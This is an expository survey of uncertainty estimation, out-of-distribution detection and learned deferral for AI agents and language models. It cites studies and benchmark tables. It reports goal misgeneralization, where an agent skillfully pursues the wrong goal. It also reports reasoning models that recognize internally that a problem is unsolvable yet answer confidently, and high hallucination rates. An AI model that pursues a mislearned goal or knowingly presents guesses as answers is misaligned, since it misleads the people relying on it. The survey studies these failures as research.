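An agent can fail in a world that looks familiar because it learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points. In training, the coin was always against the wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it and continued skillfully to the wall.

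This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same experiment to illustrate it. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward, so the data favored neither goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a formal proof that such ambiguous training can produce an agent with the wrong goal.

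A designer who knows about the ambiguity can resolve it with more varied training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level, and the agent then learned to collect it anywhere. If nobody has noticed the ambiguity, the problem is harder, because the agent would have to recognize its own uncertainty and call for help.

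An early experiment on calling for help provided some support for using ensembles. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), researchers trained five agents to estimate how well a game was going. When the agents had trained on only ten levels, the spread of their estimates improved predictions of a fatal mistake one step ahead. But letting the ensemble choose the actions did not significantly reduce such mistakes on average.

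In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and colleagues tested five rules for when an agent facing the moved coin should ask a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. Under four of the rules, the first agent asked for help when the probability or logit of either its preferred action or the action it had chosen was low. Under the fifth, it asked when its probabilities were spread over many actions. The thresholds came from its behavior in training. For example, it could ask for help when its highest action probability was as low as the lowest 20% of those in training. All five rules improved on the agent's performance without help, even when it asked rarely.

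That is a low standard, because a mentor who knows the goal helps even when called at random moments. Plaut describes a stricter comparison that Czempin and colleagues used in *Getting by goal misgeneralization with a little help from an expert* (2026). A call for help meant deferring to the mentor for the rest of the level, and the baseline called at the start of a randomly chosen share of levels. If the agent averaged 8 points alone and the mentor 10, for example, random calls in 30% of levels would give an average of 8.6. A detector is useful only if it scores higher than this with the same number of calls.

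Two simple rules did best. One called for help when the highest action probability was below a threshold. The other ignored the game and called with a fixed probability at every step. Thel​atter's success makes sense because it in effect detects that a level is taking too long. A level ends when the agent gets the coin, so an agent waiting at the wall keeps getting chances to call. With a 1% chance per step, the probability of a call is 39% in a level that takes 50 steps and over 99% in one that takes 500.

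Ensembles did no better than random calls, and neither did SVDD, a method that fits a sphere around familiar examples and measures how far a new one is from the center. The researchers applied SVDD both to the game's images and to the agent's internal features.

Plaut suggests that moving the coin, a small yellow object, is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect, and leaves the explanation to future work. A more specific possibility follows from Li and colleagues' argument. An agent that always finds the coin at the wall has little need to represent the coin's position, just as the airplane, cat and truck classifier had little need to represent what distinguishes dogs. Its features might then barely change when the coin moves. Several agents trained on the same levels could all learn to run right, so they would agree with one another even as they passed the coin. The image-based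 version does not depend on the agent's features, but it could still miss the change because the coin occupies few pixels and every level already looks different.

Examples of when a robot needs help can provide information that a general score lacks. *INSIGHT* (2025) compared thresholds on the uncertainty of a robot's control model with a detector trained on such examples, under conditions similar to those in training. The entropy threshold caught 82% of the moments when the robot needed help, but only 32% of its alarms were correct. The trained detector caught 78%, and 80% of its alarms were correct. To train such a detector for CoinRun, someone would first have to know that a coin in the wrong place was a reason to ask for help.

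Calling at random steps also works only because the wrong goal is harmless. An agent that reaches the wall without the coin has lost only time, because the mentor can still go back for the coin. Plaut proposes a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent, so a call from the wall would come too late.

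## What language models know about the limits of their knowledge

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities, as an image classifier does for its classes. An image classifier's training set is usually known, so a researcher can ask whether a new image resembles it. It is hard even to define what resembling the training data would mean for a language model.

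### Familiar to which stage of training?

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Later stages use examples of instructions with good responses, and often people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that each stage has its own distribution of data, and that users' inputs have another. They therefore call an input out-of-distribution only with respect to a particular stage. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary for pretraining but unlike any of the instruction examples. If the model fails on it, the cause is poor instruction-following rather than a lack of knowledge.

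Outsiders can rarely check this, because companies often keep the pretraining data secret. Access would not solve the problem, because many out-of-distribution scores need the average features of the training data. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) note in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that averaging over a whole pretraining collection takes too much computation. A small sample could give a biased average because the data are so varied.

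Even if a detector perfectly identified what a model doesn't know, the model would still have to decide what to do next. Yesterday's news and the product of two twenty-digit numbers may both be missing from the training data, but a search would help with the first and a calculator with the second.

Researchers therefore often measure uncertainty instead of unfamiliarity, and Plaut defends uncertainty as a useful proxy when the training data are undisclosed. However, a model can be confident about an unfamiliar input, like the classifier that confidently labeled dogs as trucks.

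### Token probabilities

The simplest signal is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Perplexity combines these over an answer of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ )

Here pₜ is the probability the model assigned to token t given everything before it. A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean more uncertainty.

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a sentence, so it can be low even when the model is unsure of the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a date. If the model gives the date a probability of 0.2 and every other token 0.99, the perplexity is 1.09. A sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.11, so it counts as less certain, although the model may be unsure only about the wording.

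Liu and colleagues tried to improve on perplexity by adapting scores from image classification. One of them measures how far the model's features are from the point where a different token would have won. For the chosen token a and an alternative b, this distance is approximately

(logit of a − logit of b) / ‖wₐ − w_b‖

where w_a and w_b are the weights that the last layer uses for the two tokens. The score averages this over the most likely alternatives and over all the steps of the answer, after adjusting for the size of the features. On commonsense questions answered by a small Llama model, perplexity separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.63, and the distance score reached 0.69 with 1,000 alternatives. That is a real gain at little cost, but it still ranks almost a third of the pairs the wrong way round.

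### Miscalibrated but informative

Researchers have disagreed about whether token probabilities indicate a model's confidence. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) studied this in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* using multiple-choice questions, where the model's choice is a single token, the letter of the answer. The full study covers 15 models on five datasets. The figures below come from a 2024 version with 14 chat models, which developers had trained further to respond to users.

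The chat models were consistently overconfident. More accurate models were not clearly better calibrated, since the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was only −0.21 and not statistically significant. Earlier work had found good calibration in base models, which have only been pretrained.

A badly calibrated probability can still be useful. If a model gave every right answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, the numbers would be wrong as probabilities, yet a threshold of 0.85 would catch every error. Plaut and colleagues measured this kind of ranking by AUROC, with right and wrong answers in place of familiar and unfamiliar inputs:

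| Model | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

Across all 14 models, accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.83. SOLAR and Mixtral were exceptions: both answered more questions correctly than Llama 2 70B but had lower AUROCs. Plaut and colleagues conclude that the later training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

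Calibration still matters for choosing a threshold. A calibrated model that answers only when its confidence is above 95% will be wrong at most 5% of the time, and nobody has to test it first. Choosing a threshold for a miscalibrated model requires questions with known answers. Plaut and colleagues used 20 such questions to set a threshold below which the model would abstain. They gave one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and minus one or minus two for a wrong answer. With either penalty, the models scored substantially higher than when they answered every question.

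The study shows that probabilities help to find wrong answers to exam-style questions, but it did not test unfamiliar ones. Each question also had a right answer among its options. If none of the options were right, one letter could still get a high probability, as one of the two wrong hypotheses about the coin did. Newer reasoning models write out long working before they answer. This working has usually settled the choice by the time the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability may reveal little about whether the working was sound.

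### Asking, sampling and looking inside

A user who cannot see token probabilities can ask any model how confident it is. The reply is itself generated text, however, and may not reflect the process that produced the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which such statements of confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new kinds of questions, and one in which extra training improved them.

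Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. The comparison has to concern meaning, because "1912" and "It was in 1912" are different strings but the same answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, trace the idea to work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. Their measure, semantic entropy, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates the entropy of the groups:

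semantic entropy = −Σ (share of group) × log₂ (share of group)

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, with different wording each time. Seven answers mean 1912, two mean 1913 and one means 1921. The semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten meant 1912, it would be zero. Entropy calculated from the exact wording would be 3.3 bits in both cases.

Semantic entropy misses an error that the model repeats every time, just as an ensemble misses the error when all its members classify a dog as a truck. It also multiplies the computation by the number of samples. Liu and colleagues add that it suits short factual answers better than reasoning, because two sound solutions to a problem may use quite different steps.

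A probe avoids repeated sampling by using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing each token. Researchers collect the activations for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the label. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right. Liu and colleagues warn that probes can be sensitive to distribution shift. This is a serious weakness here because a probe trained on history questions may stop working on the unfamiliar inputs it was meant to flag.

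Some features inside a language model respond to whether a name is familiar. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic looked for these features in Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a second network to represent the model's activations with only a few active features at a time. They found features for declining to answer that were active by default, and features for known names that suppressed them. The model declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, but it made up an answer when the researchers activated the features for known names.

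The same mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers suspected that recognizing his name had suppressed the features that lead the model to decline, even though it could not recall a real paper of his. A familiar name is therefore poor evidence that the model can answer a particular question about that person.

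### Questions that have no answer

Internal signals are useful only if they affect what the model does. AbstentionBench tests that behavior with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Pointing out the missing weight counts as abstaining, so a model can pass by asking for it. Other questions contain a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion, or have no known answer.

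Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets and mainly measured recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall.

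The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary information, even though reasoning training concentrates on those subjects. The models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. When the researchers let one model reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

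The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem is unsolvable but do not state this in their responses. This suggests that much of the failure occurs between detecting a problem and responding to it. That would also explain why an instruction describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

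The 24% figure comes from two pairs of models from early 2025, and results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of effort were mixed. The automatic judge of whether a response abstained agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding only correct answers can damage abstention, but not that every reasoning model must have this problem.

### How often current models guess

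Newer evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search engine or other tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect, while an admission of uncertainty counts as no attempt. The test then calculates

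hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Jackson and colleagues cite the explanation, discussed in a later section, that most tests reward a lucky guess and give nothing for abstaining.

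The current version, with 3,000 questions, leaves out those that had become too easy. The next table combines autumn 2026 results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for the Gemini models and from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for the GPT models:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
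| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |

Argon's highest effort setting is "high", according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On the firm's general set of tasks, Argon at this setting wrote 62,000 tokens per task, more than twice the 27,000 that GPT-6 Astra wrote at max effort.

A model could know nothing and still have a hallucination rate of 0% by never answering, so the test also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort answered 68% correctly but had a net score of only 46, so it answered about 22% incorrectly. That implies a hallucination rate of about 69%, higher than Astra's. Argon's net score was not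 among the three best, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Carbon's profile is more useful if a person is available to answer what the model cannot. The person would receive many questions, but the model would give few wrong answers. With Fable 5.1, more than one answer in five would be wrong, and no abstention would alert the person to the error.

These results also weaken any general claim that reasoning prevents abstention, because Argon reasons at length and rarely guesses. OpenAI's models have improved too, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, without a loss of accuracy. Those figures predate the current version of the test, so the later 59% does not show that OpenAI's models got worse. But AA-Omniscience cannot show whether current models would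 pass AbstentionBench, because its questions all have answers and its instructions invite the model to abstain, which AbstentionBench's instructions do not do by default. AA-Omniscience also tests obscure knowledge more than novelty, since fewer than 2% of its original questions concerned facts that first became public in 2025.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in the strict sense is possible for text if someone specifies what counts as familiar. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose narrow task was summarizing BBC news articles. Earlier researchers had noticed that such a model might summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

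The usual method for detecting unfamiliar text represents each token of the input as a list of numbers, averages the lists, and calculates the Mahalanobis distance of the average from the training data. Averaging can erase the differences between familiar and unfamiliar text. For example, if every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and another at (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has one at (−1, 1) and another at (1, −1), both kinds average to (0, 0) and so have the same distance.

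AP-OOD instead learns a set of directions and gives more weight to tokens with larger values along them. Along the direction (1, 1), the familiar tokens have values of 2 and −2, and their weighted average is about 1.9. Both unfamiliar tokens have a value of 0, so any weighted average of them is 0, and the averages distinguish the two kinds of text.

The table gives AUROCs for telling other texts from BBC articles. Perplexity uses the summary that the model wrote, and the other two methods use the input:

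| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Articles from many newspapers | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Reddit posts | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chat conversations | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every method recognized a different type of text more easily than news from a different publisher. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than guessing because the model was often more confident about its summaries of unfamiliar articles than of familiar ones. AP-OOD was less successful on English-to-French translation, where it missed 70% of the unfamiliar texts with a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

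For a general-purpose model whose training data is unknown, a designer can choose a reference set to use instead. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 harmless requests to AI assistants and flagged any text that was far from its nearest neighbors among them. Their detector used no harmful examples in training. With a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts in one collection, it wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless requests, compared with 75% for the best competing method.

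Part of that success may come from style. The offensive texts were social-media posts, while the harmless ones were instructions to an assistant, so a detector could separate them without recognizing offensive content. However, the detector also reduced wrongful refusals by 75% on a separate test designed to measure them. It treats a request as unfamiliar if it is unlike the 40,000 chosen requests, so it could flag a harmless question that the language model answers well or pass an ordinary-looking question that the model cannot answer.

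### When errors build up over many steps

An agent is a language model that plans and uses tools such as web search or a file system. It may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a wrong assumption at the start can spoil the rest. Some uncertainty also comes from outside the model, for example when a tool returns bad data, and reading the model's activations can't measure it.

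Lin and colleagues show that good calibration at each step does not give good calibration for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and is 95% confident in each, and each step is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right in 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of runs. If errors always occur together, because one misunderstanding ruins every step, all ten are right in 95% of runs. If no run ever contains more than one error, all ten are right in 50%. The agent's confidence in each step is calibrated in all three cases, so that confidence alone cannot give the chance that the task succeeds.

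The researchers then tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. They compared confidence with success at several checkpoints using expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. Errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Timing alone had also been a good signal in the game with the moved coin.

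Combining all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. For example, suppose an agent always reports 70% confidence, and it succeeds in 80% of cases at early checkpoints and 60% of an equal number at late ones. Its overall success rate is 70%, which matches its reported confidence. But it is overconfident by ten points at the late checkpoints, when it may be about to commit to a result.

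Lin and colleagues argue for a confidence estimate that is available while the agent works, because a score at the end comes too late to prevent a harmful step. They also separate the chance of failure from the benefit of intervening. An agent may be likely to fail because a website is down, and a person's advice would not help. Another agent may be fairly likely to succeed but about to delete the wrong files, which it could avoid by asking a person one question.

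## The decision to act, ask or stop

Whether a system should act, ask or stop depends on how likely it is to be wrong, but also on how much harm a mistake would do, how disruptive an interruption would be, and how likely it is that someone else would do better.

### Abstaining at a fixed cost

C. K. Chow set out the basic rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a system is right with probability b, an error costs L, and giving no answer costs c. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − b)L, so the system should abstain when

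1 − b > c/L

If an error is 20 times as bad as abstaining, the system should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 5%. The threshold depends only on that ratio. A better model would use the same threshold but abstain less often.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how often the system abstains at each threshold. Suppose a slightly stricter threshold makes a system abstain on one more case in a hundred, and those cases had about a 5% chance of error. The overall error rate then falls by about 0.05 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without anyone checking the answers. Both this calculation and Chow's rule require correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

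### Counting the helper

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every abstention, but the actual loss depends on how well the next person handles the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe a skin cancer detector that often misdiagnoses a form without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing that form, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues call their approach learning to defer and prove that Chow's kind of abstention is the special case in which the next person's expected loss is always the same.

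Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the rule exactly for the case where asking is free. The system should defer when its probability of being right is no higher than the helper's. A cost of asking is easy to add. Let q be the helper's chance of being right. Acting costs (1 − b)L on average and deferring costs c + (1 − q)L, so the system should defer when

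b < q − c/L

With q = 0.95, c = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 0.90. It drops to 0.55 if the helper is right 60% of the time, and rises to 0.95, which is Chow's threshold, if the helper is always right.

The system may also have a safe fallback, such as leaving the counter alone. If the fallback costs 5, the cheapest choice varies as follows:

| System's chance of being right | Helper's chance | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring | Cost of stopping | Cheapest |
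|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 2 | 5 | Act |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 8 | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 8 | 9 | 5 | Stop |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 4 | 9 | 5 | Act |

Unfamiliarity alone is therefore no reason to defer. It usually lowers b, but it can also lower q, because a situation that is new to the system may also be new to the helper. The value of q must be the helper's accuracy on the kind of case at hand. That accuracy may change over time, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) bases deferral partly on the expert's recent results.

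### When some mistakes cost more

A single L is too simple if one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon on a given day. Their main scenario assigns a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the classifier predicts a safe day, its only possible mistake is a miss, so a perfect reviewer is worth consulting when the chance of error exceeds 1%. If it predicts a warm day, the threshold is 33%.

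Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the cases sent for review. Yu and colleagues' classifier was right on about 93% of those cases, about the same as its overall accuracy, because their system picks cases by the expected cost of a mistake, not just its likelihood. In simulations, reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

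Much of the reduction in loss in this study needed no reviewer. Without review, the classifier's ordinary predictions led to a loss of about 2.6 per day. Making it predict "warm" more readily cut this to 0.60. Chow's rule, which sent 31% of days to a perfect reviewer, cut it to 0.42. Before testing how much a reviewer helps, a designer should therefore make sure that the system on its own chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

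Yu and colleagues also trained a separate model to estimate the risk of error from six kinds of signal, including the classifier's confidence and the input's distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but its decisions cost 0.57 per day, more than those of Chow's rule. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks risks, while a threshold as low as 1% also requires accurate estimates of small probabilities.

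### Waiting for more evidence

A system in the middle of a task can also carry on and decide later. Suppose b is 0.85, the costs are the same as before, and the helper is right 95% of the time. Acting now has an expected cost of 3 and deferring now has one of 2. A quick check that costs 0.1 would raise b to 0.99 three times in four and lower it to 0.43 otherwise. The system should not expect the check to make it more confident, because b would still average 0.85. But the check lets it act after a good result, at a cost of 0.2, and defer after a bad one, at a cost of 2. The expected total, including the check, is 0.75, much less than the cost of deferring at once.

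This is an optimal-stopping problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between stopping and paying for more evidence. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies it to a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through its answer. The same mathematics would apply to a human helper, although a person's time usually costs more. If the small model could only choose between deferring now and finishing alone, it should defer at step t when

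b < q − c/L + (T − t)k/L

where T is the total number of steps and k is the cost of each. The last term makes deferring more attractive early on because it saves the remaining work.

This formula leaves out the value of waiting. To include it, Shaikh works backwards from the last step, where the threshold is q − c/L. At each earlier step, Shaikh compares the cost of deferring with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of choosing well afterwards. At every step, the best policy is to defer when b is at or below a threshold, but that threshold changes over time.

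In Shaikh's main simulation, a small model produces an answer in 40 steps and can defer to a larger model that is right 90% of the time. The penalty is 0.002 for each step, 0.15 for deferring and 1 for an error. The small model's initial chance of success is 0.60, below the simple formula's starting threshold of 0.83, so it often defers at the first step, before it has learned much about the task. The optimal threshold rises only from 0.02 to 0.08 over almost the whole answer, then jumps to 0.75 at the last step, when no more evidence can arrive.

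| Policy | Correct answers | Share of tasks deferred | Average cost, excluding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 |

The threshold can fall as well as rise. When the penalty for each step is ten times as large, finishing an answer from the start carries a larger penalty than deferring. The threshold is then close to 1 for the first 20 steps, falls to about 0.2 near step 37, and rises again. A fixed rule such as "ask early" or "ask only when stuck" will therefore be wrong for some tasks.

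Shaikh also tested a real pair of models on 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62% of them and the large one 81%. Running averages of the small model's token-level uncertainty provided the estimate of b. When the small model deferred as soon as b fell below a fixed threshold, the pair solved 75% of the tasks and generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model would have alone. Waiting for the small model to finish each answer before deciding took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These totals count tokens from both models equally, so the pair would actually have used more computation than the small model alone. The test also used only a fixed threshold, so the evidence for a changing one comes only from theory and simulation.

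The large model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, or 56%. Its overall accuracy of 81% is therefore too high a value of q for the tasks that most need a helper.

### Help that comes too late

Waiting can also do harm if the system takes actions it cannot undo. In the example with the quick check, waiting reduces the expected loss by 1.25. If an irreversible mistake adds a loss of 20, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of making one in the meantime exceeds about 6%. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that an agent's uncertainty estimate should be judged partly by whether it gives a warning while recovery is still possible.

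Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer falls as an agent works. They gave language-model agents tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it at a set point during the work. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded in at least one of three attempts, for tasks that normally take 6 to 20 actions. "Goal" means the agent did not know exactly what to produce, and "input" means it did not know which data to use.

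| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

On tasks this short, the 10% point is the first or second action, so an agent that is unsure of its goal has to ask almost immediately. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through the task. The evidence is thin, because the gain at 30% and 50% was only three points and the groups were small. An answer at 90% seems to have done harm, perhaps because the agent tried to rework a nearly finished task.

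Late help can still be useful. In a set of code-repair tasks, telling the agent about a missing rule when it was 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.68. Gulati and colleagues explain differences in the value of late help by commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. In their model, if that share is 40%, an answer is worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start. This assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions, so working on a draft or a copy should keep help valuable for longer.

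A system can account for this decline by comparing deferral now with deferral one step later, rather than with never deferring. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) describes a method that makes this comparison using a model of how the patient's condition will develop. The method can defer before problems occur, and it gave a better balance between outcomes and the number of deferrals on both simulated and real data.

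### What a wrong estimate costs

All these rules need b, but a system has only an estimate of it, b̂. Shaikh derives a limit on the damage a wrong estimate can do when the choice is between deferring now and finishing alone. The estimate changes the decision only if b and b̂ lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra cost is then L times the distance from b to the threshold, and that distance cannot be larger than the gap between b and b̂. On average, therefore,

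extra cost ≤ L × average of |b − b̂|

This holds if the threshold is set where acting and deferring lead to the same loss. With any other threshold, the extra loss can be higher.

With the threshold at 0.90 again, the system acts if b̂ is 0.97. If b is really 0.92, acting is the right choice and the error in b̂ adds no loss. If b is really 0.5, acting has an expected loss of 10 instead of 2. The extra 8 is close to the limit of 20 × 0.47, or 9.4.

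Such large gaps are most likely in novel situations. Developers fit and check b̂ on familiar cases, which doesn't ensure that it will fall when the input is new, as with the classifier that confidently labeled dogs as trucks. The average gap can hide this problem. If the estimate is perfect in 99% of cases and off by 0.47 in the other 1%, the average gap is less than 0.005, but the system's loss in the novel cases is five times what it should be.

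Shaikh simulated this failure by making some of the tasks that the small model would get wrong look like ones it would get right. When 30% of those tasks looked this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks deferred fell from 47% to 37%, even though the system was making more mistakes.

Good calibration is not enough either. A system that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 90% it would defer every case, including those it was certain to get right. Shaikh recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), because it also rewards telling easy cases from hard ones. However, a Brier score measured on familiar cases also doesn't show how reliable the reported probabilities are on new ones.

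Yu and colleagues tried a more direct remedy: their system put the chance of error at 50% or more whenever an input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data was unusually large, whatever the classifier's confidence. They tested it at ten other river stations, where the classifier was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The system flagged every day at every station and sent them all to the reviewer. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, this policy had the lowest total loss at eight of the ten stations. When the reviewer could see only a fixed share of the days, the system selected days hardly any better than Chow's rule did. A novelty score can therefore indicate that b̂ is unreliable without providing a better estimate.

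### Learned deferral on corrupted images

A developer can also train a model to make the decision directly, without estimating b and q separately. Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to a classifier and train it on examples that include both the correct label and the expert's answer. Training rewards the model for putting a high probability on the correct label, and also on "defer" if the expert was right. With enough data, the output for each label becomes its true probability divided by 1 + q, and the output for "defer" becomes q/(1 + q). Suppose two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 80% of the time. The outputs are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the model defers, which is correct because its best label has only a 70% chance of being right.

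Training the classifier together with the rule for when to defer lets the classifier specialize. Mozannar and Sontag give an abstract example with two groups of cases and a classifier too simple to handle both. If the expert is perfect on the larger group, the classifier should learn only the smaller group and defer the rest to the expert. A classifier trained alone would try to fit all the cases and might do badly on both groups.

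But a model learns when to defer from its training data, just as it learns its other outputs, so its behavior on new kinds of input is uncertain. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) tested this on about 101,000 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. It compared two learned-deferral methods with five that defer when a measure of uncertainty passes a threshold. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise as it defers more.

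The learned methods had trouble even on ordinary images. As they deferred more images, accuracy rose at first, then began to fall once they deferred about 15% in one case and 40% in the other. One of the methods had learned a shortcut, deferring mostly images of diseased eyes whether or not it would have misclassified them.

The researchers then added blur or random noise to the test images. Lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes made one learned method defer less, when it should have deferred more. On noisy images, the other method kept deferring images it would have classified correctly and retaining those it got wrong, at every rate of deferral.

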